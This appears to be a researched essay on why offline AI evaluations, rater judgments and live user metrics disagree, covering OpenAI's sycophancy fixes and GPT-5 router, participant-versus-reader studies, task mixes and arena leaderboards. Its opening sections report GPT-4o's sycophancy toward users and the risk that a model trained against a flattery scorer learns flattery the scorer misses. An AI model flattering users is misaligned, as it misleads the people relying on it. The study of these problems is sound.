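On 2 May OpenAI promised to treat bad behavior, including deception and personality problems, as a reason to block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also said it would test for sycophancy before launches, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase. It promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

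OpenAI published sycophancy test results in August in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety document released with its next major model. The offline sycophancy score, where lower is better, fell 64%, from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model. OpenAI also checked a random sample of replies from early A/B tests and found sycophancy 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users than with GPT-4o. These reductions are close to the offline one, although a score and a frequency are different quantities. In April, OpenAI had used the A/B test to see how users responded to the assistant, and this time it also used one to examine the assistant's replies.

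OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5. If the tests rely on a similar scorer, they could miss the same kinds of flattery that training missed.

In October 2025 OpenAI added more evaluation sets, including ones for mental health and emotional reliance. For an update in August 2026, it ran its safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning setting because the vast majority of people use the model that way.

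There is less evidence on the other promises. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* announce small changes in tone, such as a March 2026 reduction in teaser phrases like "You'll never believe". That entry lists improvements but no known limitations. The notes also mention early testers of some models, without specifying whether they were volunteers in an alpha phase. None of these documents describes OpenAI blocking a launch because testers objected even though the metrics looked good. A company could easily keep such a decision private, so it is unknown whether OpenAI has ever used the rule.

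Return visits remained important to OpenAI. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5 was less validating and that some users found it cold. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Lambert had written in May that, for the leading people who train model behavior at AI companies, user retention "isn't remotely on their radar." Both accounts can be true, because the people who train a model aren't necessarily the ones who decide which version to launch.

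### The router withdrawn in December 2025

GPT-5 came with a router, a program that chose between a fast model and a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. According to the system card, the router chose based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools needed, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trained the router on measured correctness, which replies people preferred, and when users switched models themselves.

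Many more people used the reasoning model as a result. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* cites figures Altman gave shortly after the launch. Use of reasoning models rose from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. These users should have received better answers, at least by offline measures. On a test of short factual questions without web access, the reasoning model was right 55% of the time and the fast model 46%.

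On 11 December 2025 OpenAI removed automatic switching for free users and for subscribers to Go, a low-cost plan. These users then got the fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, unless they selected Thinking from a menu. According to The Decoder's summary of a WIRED report, a source familiar with the situation said automatic switching had reduced the number of daily active users because reasoning models could take minutes to answer. If this is accurate, offline tests and a live metric supported opposite choices, as in the invented example of the slower model that raters preferred.

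However, The Decoder gives no size for the fall, no dates and no control group. OpenAI might have seen the fall in an A/B test, or only in total usage after GPT-5 came out. If it was only in total usage, the router would be hard to blame, because the launch changed many other things. Fortune (2025) reported that the uproar over GPT-5 led OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o for paying users, and that the company said it had fixed faulty routing.

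Altman's figures allow a rough check of the source's claim. If the router's only effect was to give the reasoning model to an extra 6% of free users, and these were the same people every day, about one in six of them would have had to stay away on a typical day for total daily use to fall by 1%. If the router reached different people on different days, a smaller effect on each person could cause the same fall.

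### Waiting, cost or dislike

The source's explanation, waiting time, is plausible because much shorter delays reduced use in Google's search experiments. The compar:IA data don't show whether delays also reduce return visits to assistants.

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* emphasizes saving money. Reasoning takes more computation, and most free users would probably accept the default model. Cost could explain why OpenAI withdrew the router, but it can't explain why people would use ChatGPT less, because free users don't pay for the computation. OpenAI may have wanted both to cut costs and to keep people using ChatGPT.

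Gizmodo also mentions that users had revolted against automatic routing. OpenAI gave a similar explanation, saying in its release notes that the change was meant "to maximize choice" and telling WIRED that, according to user feedback, free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience. But OpenAI kept the router for Plus and Pro subscribers, whose use of reasoning had risen by more percentage points. A general dislike of routing doesn't explain that difference well. Cost explains it better, since subscribers help pay for the computation. Waiting time also explains it better, if subscribers ask harder questions and are more patient.

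An A/B test could separate the effect of waiting from the effect of dislike by slowing the fast model to the router's speed for one group, as in the invented example. If that group came back less often than users who got the fast model at normal speed, waiting alone could reduce use. OpenAI hasn't published such a test.

The router had also been sending conversations with signs of psychological distress to models better suited to handle them. OpenAI justified ending this for free users by citing GPT-5.2 Instant's better scores on safety benchmarks, so it relied on offline evaluations for that part of the decision.

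### What has happened to routing since

OpenAI kept adjusting the balance between speed and quality. According to its release notes, it shortened GPT-5.2's default thinking time in January 2026 because it had "observed users prefer faster responses", and again in February based on testing. Shorter thinking also saves computation, so the cost explanation fits these changes equally well.

Automatic switching became optional for paying users. Then in August 2026 OpenAI merged the two kinds of model for Plus and Pro subscribers, as it had planned since GPT-5's launch. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a single model for quick and deep answers, with a slider for how much thought it puts into each one. Free users got a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and a Think button for harder questions. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* points out that the button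 makes Luna reason for longer and doesn't switch to a stronger model. OpenAI objected to calling this a weaker experience, arguing that Luna was better than the previous free default.

In its October 2026 release notes, OpenAI announced GPT-6 for free and paying users but did not announce a return of automatic switching for free users. GPT-6 can start answering while it is still thinking and add to the answer later, so users have something to read sooner. If waiting was the main problem, this should make it easier to bring the router back for free users, which OpenAI said in December 2025 it might do once the technology improved.

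## People who took part in a conversation compared with people who read it

OpenAI's testers and its users had different conversations with GPT-4o, so their disagreement could have come from differences between the people or between the conversations. A simpler experiment rules out the second explanation by having two people rate the same conversation. The participant chats with an assistant and rates the conversation, and the reader rates it from the transcript. Both are raters, and neither is necessarily a user of a live product.

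Most benchmarks in 2022 scored a model's finished output from the outside. In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) argued that researchers should also study the whole exchange, ask the person who took part, and measure enjoyment along with quality. Dialogue researchers had already worked on each of these ideas, as the paper acknowledges, but Lee and colleagues combined them and tried them on five tasks with four models and 1,015 recorded sessions.

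The results don't show that participants are better judges than readers. People solving crosswords found TextDavinci, an OpenAI model, more helpful than the other three models. But it significantly improved their accuracy on only one of five puzzles, and on another they did worse with it. Lee and colleagues suspect that participants mistook its fluent, confident errors for help. An outsider with the answer key would have judged the model's helpfulness more accurately than the participants did.

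A model's accuracy when tested alone could also be a misleading guide to how well it helped people. A small model called TextBabbage was the least accurate of the four when it answered quiz questions alone, but people answering nutrition questions did best with it as their assistant. Most results did not show such a reversal.

### The same transcripts, judged twice

Svikhnushina and Pu directly compared participants with readers. They started with 1,920 dialogues between crowd workers and four chatbots (Blender, MIME, MEED and Plain). Each participant had played someone in an assigned emotional situation, happy or unhappy. After a six-turn conversation, the participant rated how polite, empathetic, likable and repetitive the chatbot was and how much sense it made, and gave an overall rating. Svikhnushina and Pu then recruited new crowd workers to read the dialogues and answer the same questions,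 with three readers for each task.

The participants' ratings differed between chatbots and between happy and unhappy conversations, and some chatbots did better than others in one of the two kinds of conversation. The readers' ratings separated only one chatbot from the rest and showed no detectable effect of emotion.

For single dialogues, the correlation between readers' and participants' scores was 0.32. For each chatbot's average score, it was 0.97, but the rank correlation was only 0.61 and not statistically significant. This can happen when one chatbot scores far above or below the others. Readers who notice that difference will produce a high ordinary correlation even if they put the remaining chatbots in the wrong order. A developer comparing two similar versions of an assistant needs to know how chatbots with close scores rank.

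However, taking part may not explain most of the gap. GPT-4 also only read the transcripts, and its scores for single dialogues correlated at 0.59 with the participants' scores. The transcripts must therefore have contained information about the participants' opinions that the human readers missed. GPT-4 had an advantage, though, because its instructions came from the same researchers' earlier work on approximating participants' scores.

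The human readers also barely agreed with one another. On a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.11 for the overall rating and 0.05 for politeness. With agreement that low, even the average of three readers could correlate at only about 0.5 with any other measure, however good their view of the conversation.

*Substance over Style* (Srinivas, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used more qualified readers. Thirty-one people each talked to five health-coaching agents, all built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Two agents mostly asked questions, one mostly gave advice, and two balanced questions with advice. Participants picked a scenario close to a concern of their own, such as sleep or fitness. Three professional coaches, an LLM judge (Gemini 2.0 Flash) and the participants themselves then answered the same 19 questions about the 155 transcripts, and the researchers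 averaged the coaches' scores.

The table gives intraclass correlations. These are 1 when two sets of scores are identical, and near 0 when two scores for the same conversation are no more alike than scores for different conversations.

| Questions about | Coaches and participants | LLM judge and participants | Coaches and LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Bond between coach and client | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
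| Motivational interviewing (helping people find their own reasons to change) | 0.25 | 0.26 | −0.09 |
| Goal setting | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.34 |

In this study, the human readers came closer to the participants than the LLM judge did on three of the four questionnaires, whereas in the other study GPT-4 did better than the crowd workers. The two studies differ in the readers' expertise, the models, the instructions and the subject, so neither shows that people or LLM judges are better readers in general.

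The coaches' advice had also shaped the agents they were judging. They had told the researchers that a good coach explores a client's motives, but participants who felt that an agent had done this were less satisfied with it, after accounting for their other answers. Srinivas and colleagues think this may be because one very unpopular agent often asked about motives.

These correlations measure agreement about single conversations. They don't show whether the coaches would have ranked the five agents differently from the participants, which would matter more to a developer choosing an agent.

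*Ouvia* (2026), which tested speech translation over several sessions, found no difference in average score between participants and outside raters. When some speakers dropped out, replacements rated recorded exchanges they hadn't been part of. The estimated difference in average score between the speakers' 1,358 ratings and the replacements' 380 was 0.009, well within chance error. But two groups can give the same average score and still disagree about which conversations went well.

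### What a transcript leaves out

Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025), in *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, found that participants and readers gave similar ratings on average but agreed only weakly about individual conversations. They collected 314 conversations with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and had three readers rate 96 of them. In conversations about an emotional experience, participants' average liking was 3.47 out of 5 and readers' was 3.50. But the correlation between participants' and readers' ratings was only 0.14 across the 50 such conversations that readers saw. For conversations about a factual topic, it was 0.35. With so few conversations, both correlations are imprecise, and their true values could be the same.

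The researchers had told the readers to judge as if they were the user, but this evidently didn't put them in the user's position. In one conversation, a user wrote fairly formally about doing taxes, the assistant replied with "Ah" and "huh", and the user later became more casual. The user rated the similarity between the assistant's style and their own 2 out of 5, while the readers' average rating was 4.33. Numaya and colleagues suggest that the user noticed having to adapt, while the readers noticed that the two speakers ended up sounding alike.

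A transcript also doesn't record what the user was hoping for. For *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), 11 people held 200 conversations with unnamed models. After each conversation, they answered yes-or-no questions about each turn, covering how the model had behaved and how they would have liked it to behave. Eleven language models then read the conversations and predicted the answers. All of them predicted the answers about what the model had done (at least 83% correct) more accurately than those about what the participant had wanted (77% to 83%).

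The models also had to predict which replies the participant preferred. The best model was right about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, and five of the 11 tended slightly to rank replies in the opposite order from the participant. The task was unusual because one reply in each set was the participant's own draft, and people may like their own writing for reasons no reader could share.

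Readers may also let one overall impression influence every score. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) found a strong effect of this kind among readers of transcripts from chatbots that make recommendations. Participants may do the same. In the study by Numaya and colleagues, how much participants liked a factual conversation correlated at 0.80 with how engaging they found it.

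### A companion for young caregivers

In *AI Companions for Young Adult Caregivers* (Garg, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the offline evaluation and the participants gave different impressions of the same chatbot, Carebot. It is for people aged 18 to 25 who look after a relative, partner or friend. The researchers made it by further training Google's open model Gemma 3 on 9,500 synthetic conversations between a caregiver and a supportive companion, and compared it with the original model.

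The offline results mostly favored Carebot. An LLM judge, GLM 5.2, compared both models' replies to 54 passages from interviews with real caregivers. It judged each pair twice, once in each order, and the researchers counted only consistent verdicts. Carebot won 39 of the 46 counted, or 85%. Human reviewers who didn't know which model had written which reply also clearly preferred Carebot, and called its replies warmer and less templated.

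Then 90 young people chatted about topics of their own choice, 45 with each model. Carebot's average rating was 7.38 out of 10, and the original model's was 7.44. A separate question was about the balance between emotional support and practical advice.

| Answer | Carebot | Original model |
|---|---|---|
| Too practical | 22 (49%) | 6 (13%) |
| About right | 13 (29%) | 18 (40%) |
| Too emotional | 10 (22%) | 21 (47%) |

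Of the nine outcomes, only "too practical" still differed significantly after correction for multiple tests. In the table, neither model got the balance right for most people, and the extra training mainly changed the direction of the error, which may help explain why the overall ratings were so close.

Garg and colleagues offer four explanations for the mismatch with the offline results:

- The offline tests scored single replies, while participants judged whole conversations.
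- LLM judges can favor text in their own style.
- Observers and recipients can judge empathy differently.
- The offline test messages may have resembled the training data more than they resembled what participants asked.

The second explanation is a serious problem for the 85% figure, because GLM 5.2, the judge, had also written all of Carebot's training conversations, so Carebot had learned to write like its judge. A second LLM judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, wasn't used to write the training data, and it gave each model 14 wins. But it isn't a reliable check, because it chose whichever reply came first 70% of the time, and the researchers had to discard 26 of its 54 verdicts as inconsistent.

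A biased judge can't fully explain the result, since the human reviewers also liked Carebot, but they read only 15 items per model and belonged to the project. The system prompt may also have contributed. Both models had the same instructions to give practical help and concise answers, and Carebot may have followed them more closely.

The two groups of participants weren't equivalent either. The researchers assigned models by time slot instead of at random, and about seven in ten people in the original model's group had caregiving duties, compared with about half in Carebot's. The application didn't store conversations, so nobody could show them to readers afterwards. Doing so would have tested the third explanation most directly, because participants and readers would have judged the same conversations.

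### A diet coach tested for seven weeks

Participants' ratings are still opinions. In *When LLMs Can't Help*, Li, Balloccu and colleagues (2025) also measured what people ate, how they felt and how much they used the chatbot. They started with a rule-based diet coach that commented on users' food diaries, then added two features based on language models. One reworded the coach's stock messages, and the other offered supportive advice on problems such as eating under stress.

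Both features had done well in testing. Twenty crowd workers compared original and reworded messages. They preferred the reworded version about 65% of the time and found it more natural 72% of the time. For the advice feature, the researchers compared six models and chose a version of Llama 3 because it scored best on two of three automatic measures and its answers seemed sensible when the researchers read them.

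The trial randomly assigned people to the basic coach, the coach with rewording, or the coach with both features, and 81 people completed all seven weeks. Weekly messages to the chatbot fell by more than half in every group. They fell from 24.3 to 10.2 with rewording alone and from 23.2 to 9.8 with the basic coach, so the wording that raters preferred didn't noticeably keep people chatting.

The researchers compared each pair of groups on six dietary goals, two mood scores and three measures of use, and two of the 33 comparisons were significant. People with both features moved closer to their carbohydrate goals than people with rewording alone, and their days of use declined less than the basic group's. If neither feature had any effect, we would still expect one or two significant results by chance. The chatbot also prompted the group with both features every Friday to try the advice, which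 could have added days of use by itself.

The trial could have missed a benefit from the features. With about 27 people in each group, a simple two-group comparison would reliably detect only a large difference, of about three quarters of a standard deviation. Participants also received weekly vouchers and instructions to use the chatbot at least five times a week, which would hide some of the effect of a more appealing coach.

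The trial's result is also consistent with the crowd workers' ratings. They said which message they preferred, and may well have been right that it was better worded. But nicer wording is a weak reason to eat less salt, so treating their preference as a forecast of people's diets would be a mistake.

Rewording may even have made it harder for people to get the chatbot to understand them. In the final survey, 59% of the group with rewording alone reported this problem, compared with 32% of the basic group, although both versions used the same component to interpret messages. More natural replies might have encouraged people to write more freely than the chatbot could handle. The trial didn't test this, and in groups this small the difference could be due to chance.

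### Reading and chatting at Meta

Nie and colleagues collected preferences from both kinds of rater for Meta's character models. Some raters read a ready-made conversation and ranked possible final replies. Others chatted with the character and ranked the replies after each turn. The last reward model with published results predicted the readers' choices 74.6% of the time and the chatting raters' choices 65.0% of the time. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

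Nie and colleagues don't explain this gap. They do comment on earlier reward models, which did little better than guessing on new batches of live chats. They attribute that to the changing nature of such chats, which may make the task harder or the conversations less like earlier ones. The last model had training data from every batch, so unfamiliar conversations are a less likely cause of its lower figure, but the task may still be harder. Another possibility is noisier labels. Raters who are also busy keeping a conversation going may choose more carelessly. A simple model shows why the accuracy figures alone can't settle this. Let q be the share of pairs for which the reward model predicts what the rater would prefer on careful reflection, and e the share of choices that are slips. Then

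measured accuracy = q × (1 − e) + (1 − q) × e

If q is 80% for both kinds of data, the two published figures would result if readers slipped in 9% of their choices and chatting raters in 25%, with no difference in difficulty. The same figures would result if both kinds of rater slipped 9% of the time and q was 80% for readers and about 68% for chatting raters.

Besides difficulty and carelessness, a third possible explanation is that a rater who is chatting has a firm preference based on what they hoped to get from the conversation. The reward model's input includes the character's description and the conversation but nothing about the rater, so it can't predict that part of the choice. Training it on more data of the same kind wouldn't help much.

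Another Meta experiment shows that disagreement between raters matters, but it has the same ambiguity. Three raters judged each pair of responses sampled from user traffic. A trained reward model matched one randomly chosen rater about 60% of the time, and matched the raters about 71% of the time on pairs where all three agreed. Unanimous pairs have fewer rating mistakes, but they are also likely to be easier to judge. Nie and colleagues don't report this comparison separately for reading and chatting.

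Researchers could help separate the explanations by asking the raters who chatted to judge some of their pairs again a week later, and by giving the same pairs to several readers. If the raters often reversed their choices, the labels would be noisy. If they kept their choices and the readers agreed with one another on different ones, the two groups would be judging by different standards.

### Participants are not ordinary users

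A study that uses participants instead of readers is closer to real use but still differs from it. Participants in Svikhnushina and Pu's study acted out assigned emotions. Those in Numaya and colleagues' study had to continue for about 20 messages, whereas a bored user would have left.

Srinivas and colleagues let participants stop a conversation that wasn't making progress. Two of the five agents mostly asked questions, and participants cut short 58% of conversations with one and 71% with the other, compared with 16% to 26% for the other three. These two agents also ranked lowest overall, so in this case participants' behavior matched their rankings.

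Participants and readers don't always judge a conversation the same way. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) compared three versions of a chatbot that coaches people to be more physically active. Some participants rated the version designed without empathy as the most empathetic, although the researchers found the difference obvious and an LLM judge gave that version lower scores. The study still reports that empathy had a positive effect on participants, including when they may not have preferred a more empathetic coach. A developer who chose between the versions by asking participants which they liked could have picked the one that helped them less.

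## People's own tasks compared with set test prompts

Changing the prompts can change which model wins, even when the judging stays the same. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) shows this with 15 open models and questions pooled from dozens of published tests. When the questions changed from science to art and sports, 29.5% of model pairs swapped order. An 80-billion-parameter model led on the general set, but a 30-billion-parameter model ranked above it on a set designed for a legal chatbot.

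Some rankings depend less than others on the mix of tasks. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (2024) applied 100,000 random sets of weights to the items in several tests. On ANLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another, about half of the weightings reversed the top two models. On a news summarization test, almost none changed the order of any two models. The mix of tasks matters most when two models are close overall and good at different things.

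### Copilot Arena's votes inside the editor

In *Copilot Arena*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) had programmers compare models on the code they were already writing. Their free extension for the editor Visual Studio Code showed two completions from different models, one above the other. Programmers could press Tab to insert the upper one, press Shift+Tab to insert the lower one, or ignore both and keep typing. Each insertion counted as a vote. In three months, 1,642 people cast 11,604 votes on 10 models, or about one vote for every 390 suggestions. The ranking therefore covers only the moments when someone found a completion worth inserting.

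Programmers chose the upper completion 86% of the time. The extension randomized the order, so no model benefited from being on top more often, but the habit makes models look more alike than they are. Suppose some votes always go to the upper completion and the rest ignore position. The first group must make up 72% of votes to produce the 86%. Based on the published strengths, the top model would beat the bottom one about 55% of the time overall. It would win about 70% of the time among the remaining 28% of votes, which depended on the code. Programmers may choose less automatically than this, since they took a median of six seconds to pick the upper completion.

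The extension waited until both completions were ready before showing them, so a model couldn't win by being fast. But programmers were less likely to accept either completion after a longer wait. The team therefore favored faster pairs of models, which cut the median wait from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds.

The February 2025 scores are Bradley–Terry strengths, with Codestral set to zero. They are out of date because developers have since released many newer models.

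| Group | Models and strengths |
|---|---|
| Top | DeepSeek Coder (0.07), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.06), Codestral (0.00) |
| Middle | Llama 3.1 405B (−0.04), Gemini 1.5 Flash (−0.04), Gemini 1.5 Pro (−0.05), GPT-4o (−0.06), Llama 3.1 70B (−0.07) |
| Bottom | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B (−0.13), GPT-4o mini (−0.15) |

The rank correlation was 0.62 with the coding votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare anonymous models, and 0.48 with all of the site's votes. It ranged from −0.15 to 0.10 with three static benchmarks, which score models on fixed coding problems. GitHub Copilot's team also found few clear links between its benchmarks and its A/B tests. But each correlation covers at most ten models, so even 0.62 could be due to chance. The five models in the middle group are also nearly tied, so their order means little.

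### Which differences in the code mattered

Moving from a website to an editor changes the voters as well as the tasks. To look at tasks more directly, Chi and colleagues split Copilot Arena's own votes in four ways and counted the cases in which one model's win rate against another changed by more than 16.6 percentage points.

| Split | Model pairs with a large change, out of 45 |
|---|---|
| Website and server code, or algorithm problems | 14 (31%) |
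| Longest fifth of file contexts, or shortest fifth | 8 (18%) |
| Filling a gap in code, or continuing from its end | 7 (16%) |
| Other programming languages, or Python | 3 (7%) |

Task type made the most difference and programming language the least. This fits the comparison with benchmarks, many of which consist of algorithm puzzles. Such problems made up only 18% of Copilot Arena's data. Small models such as GPT-4o mini ranked higher on the benchmarks than in the editor, and Chi and colleagues suspect that these models were trained on too many puzzles. The editor also supplied more surrounding code. Half of its contexts were longer than about 1,600 characters, and 5% were longer than 18,000. On Chatbot Arena, only 40% of coding prompts contained any code, and 2.6% asked the model to fill a gap.

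Some of these changes must be noise, because each split leaves few votes per pair. If votes were spread evenly, each pair would have about 50 votes in each fifth of the contexts. With so few, chance alone would produce a large change in about four of the 45 pairs, half the number that Chi and colleagues found. The count of 14 for task type is harder to explain by chance. The language split used all the votes, so chance had less effect on it, which may partly explain its low count.

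Random splits of the same votes would show how much of the difference between groups is noise. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) made that comparison with another collection of votes, split by task and by human language. Win probabilities were more lopsided within these groups than within random groups, so there are real differences between tasks and languages. But splitting the votes also makes rankings less certain. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) ranked models by type of prompt using about 140,000 Chatbot Arena votes, and still found wide intervals for most models' ranks.

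### The same prompt from someone's own account

Even an identical prompt can get a different reply in real use, because an assistant may use stored information about the user. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, tested this with 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States. Participants logged in to their own accounts, pasted thirteen prompts, and copied the replies into a survey. The researchers also sent the prompts repeatedly to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through an interface with no memory of earlier conversations.

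On all nine prompts that asked for recommendations, such as films or restaurants, the replies from participants' accounts were more varied than the direct replies. When the prompt asked for companies, 93% of the direct replies included Tesla, compared with 35% of those from participants' accounts. The other four prompts were benchmark questions, two on medicine and two on ethics. On one of the medical questions, participants' accounts gave all four possible answers, three of which were wrong. But the researchers had deliberately chosen benchmark questions on which direct replies already varied, so the effect on a typical question is probably smaller.

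The researchers then imitated personal histories in three ways:

- They put a randomly chosen conversation from a public collection of ChatGPT logs before the question.
- They searched the same logs for the conversations most relevant to the question and put those first.
- They gave the model a short profile of an invented user.

Profiles produced the most varied recommendations, even more varied than those from real accounts. The method succeeded in producing variety, but even a realistic amount of variation would not show that the replies match those real users get.

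Wang and colleagues tested how personalization affects scores by running 514 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, for ten simulated users. Scores varied more when these users had random histories or profiles than when the researchers repeated the test without them. Gemini 2.0 Flash also scored consistently lower with them than in any run without them. The researchers compare the spread with the 3.7-point gap between the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard, and conclude that personalization could completely reorder such a ranking.

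That conclusion goes further than the data. If personalization lowered every model's score by two points, the ranking would still be right even though the scores were wrong. The ranking changes only if some models lose more than others, and a test of two models can't show how often that happens. Other differences between the apps and the direct interface, such as built-in instructions or web search, may also have affected the participants' results. Sending the prompts from new accounts with no history would separate these effects from personalization. Still, raters who judge direct replies may be judging text that few returning users would see.

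### Better at everything, yet behind overall

In an invented example, a company lets users choose between two models. Model A has a reputation for debugging, so people bring it broken code and ask model B mostly quick questions. Raters check 1,000 conversations from each model and mark whether the reply solved the problem.

| | Quick questions solved | Debugging tasks solved | All tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
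| Model A | 180 of 200 (90%) | 480 of 800 (60%) | 660 of 1,000 (66%) |
| Model B | 680 of 800 (85%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 780 of 1,000 (78%) |

A is better at both kinds of task, but B leads by 12 points overall because debugging is harder and makes up most of A's sample. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, can occur only when the two are tested on different mixes of tasks. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021) explains that a method better in every case is also better on average if both methods face the same mix.

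Reweighting repairs it by applying one mix to both models. If quick questions make up 70% of the product's traffic and debugging makes up 30%, the scores are

A = 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 60% = 81%

B = 0.7 × 85% + 0.3 × 50% = 74.5%

and A leads by 6.5 points. The repair costs some precision, because 200 quick questions now determine most of A's score. Its 95% margin of error is about 3.1 points, compared with 2.3 if the company had sampled 700 quick questions and 300 debugging tasks in the first place.

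A side-by-side comparison gives both models the same prompts, and an A/B test assigns users at random, so this reversal shouldn't happen within either one. The two can still disagree if their mixes of prompts differ. Suppose model C beats model D in 60% of comparisons on quick questions and 40% on debugging. If 30% of the raters' prompts are quick questions and the rest are debugging, C wins 46% of comparisons and loses overall. If 70% of live prompts are quick questions, C wins 54% with that mix. Reweighting the raters' votes to match the live mix would remove this disagreement without any new ratings.

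Petrova and colleagues made the same correction for who took part, weighting their ranking of 28 models to match census data from the United States and Britain. This weighting does not correct for what participants talked about.

### Tasks that the test set lacks

Reweighting can only adjust the importance of results that exist. Suppose 20% of the company's live traffic consists of editing long documents, which the raters never saw, and the rest divides between quick questions and debugging as before. A's lead on the known tasks now contributes 0.8 × 6.5, or 5.2 points. The full lead is

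5.2 + 0.2 × (A's score on documents − B's score on documents)

So B is the better model overall if it beats A by more than 26 points on documents. The test set can't rule this out, so the company needs to test some documents. If it drops documents instead and rescales the other weights to 100%, A's lead is 6.5 points again, but only by assuming that A's lead on documents equals its average lead elsewhere.

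Test prompts can also differ from users' tasks within a category. A test set may include debugging but only in files of 20 lines, while users bring whole projects. Giving the short files more weight doesn't test how well an assistant debugs a whole project. In the example, A's users may also bring harder bugs than B's users do. If so, the table underrates A at debugging, and reweighting doesn't correct that error.

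The mix of tasks that users bring depends partly on the model. If users find that a new version can handle long documents, they may bring more of them. An A/B test that runs long enough reflects this change, but a test set weighted to match last month's traffic doesn't.

### Rankings from real use in 2026

Some newer rankings don't use set prompts. In early 2026, Cognition's *Windsurf Arena Mode Leaderboard* reported 40,000 votes from one week of side-by-side comparisons in its code editor, on programmers' own projects. Unlike Copilot Arena, it let people vote for the first reply to finish if it was good enough. Several small, fast models beat larger ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, ranked above GPT-5.2. Cognition's own fast model also did well, and the company acknowledged that this could look biased. But in the final results of 30 June, in Devin's *Arena Leaderboard* (2026), Haiku led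 GPT-5.2 by only four points, 1,015 to 1,011, which was within the margins of error of 30 and 18 points.

Arena, the company that runs Chatbot Arena, went further in June 2026 with Agent Arena, which ranks agents (assistants that use tools to carry out longer tasks) without any side-by-side votes. It assigns a random model to each user's session. At launch it averaged five signals:

- whether the user marked the task a success
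- whether the user's messages contained more praise than complaints
- whether the agent fixed its work when corrected
- how quickly it recovered from failed commands
- whether it tried to use tools that don't exist

This is closer to an A/B test than to a rater study. Nobody judges the last two signals, so an agent can gain or lose points for errors that the user never notices. Random assignment also prevents the kind of reversal in the example, at least among models available at the same time. A model that joins later is tested on later tasks, which is partly why Arena gives recent sessions more weight.

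The ranking of models still depends on the task. In the overall ranking that Arena (2026) published on 6 December, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was fourth with 1,307 points and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was 13th with 1,228. In Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) of 22 November, Astra was sixth with 1,313 and Carbon was seventh with 1,291. The two weeks between the rankings may explain some of the difference, but a company choosing a coding agent could reasonably pick a different model from a company choosing a general one. Having a user in the test may matter too. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) found that a ranking based on recorded coding sessions agreed more closely with Agent Arena's ranking (rank correlation 0.80) than a benchmark with no user did (0.53).

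Real tasks on a public platform are still a particular selection of tasks. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper about the French government's website, warns that the site's ranking depends on the prompts, who visits, and who chooses to take part. Anyone can also send prompts that suit a favorite model. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) found that choosing prompts this way could raise a model by as much as 15 to 20 places in a vote-based ranking.

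Popularity rankings can also mislead because users choose which model to use for each task. Kilo, which makes a coding assistant, promotes a leaderboard based on which models its users choose for their work. Programmers may send routine edits to a cheap model and save an expensive one for bugs the cheap one couldn't fix. The cheap model would then lead in usage, and probably in success rate too, even if the expensive one were better at both kinds of work.

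## Disagreement and error among raters

Raters also disagree when they read the same replies to the same prompt. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied the individual votes behind two public datasets that developers use to train reward models. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of replies. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored both replies in each of about 12,000 pairs. Raters favored opposite replies in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, not counting pairs on which every rater had at most a slight preference.

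A developer who sees raters disagree needs to know why, because more votes will correct careless mistakes but won't remove differences in what people want.

### Slips, tastes and questions with several right answers

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) separates three causes of disagreement. Raters may lose attention, interpret the question differently, or find several answers reasonable on a form that accepts only one.

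The form raters fill in can make their labels conflict even when they agree about a reply. Suppose it asks whether a reply is helpful, yes or no, and two raters both think the reply is half helpful, but one habitually answers yes in such cases and the other answers no. Guerdan and colleagues prove that even if raters never make mistakes, nobody can work out from these labels alone which answers the raters found reasonable. The solution is to let raters tick every answer they would accept, or to add a "maybe" for cases where both yes and no are reasonable.

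| Cause | If the same rater judges again | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Lapse of attention | The answer often changes | Attention checks or more ratings |
| Different taste or interpretation | The answer usually stays the same | Clearer instructions if the question was ambiguous; otherwise, reporting the split |
| Several acceptable answers | The answer may change or follow a habit | Options such as "maybe" or "both acceptable" |

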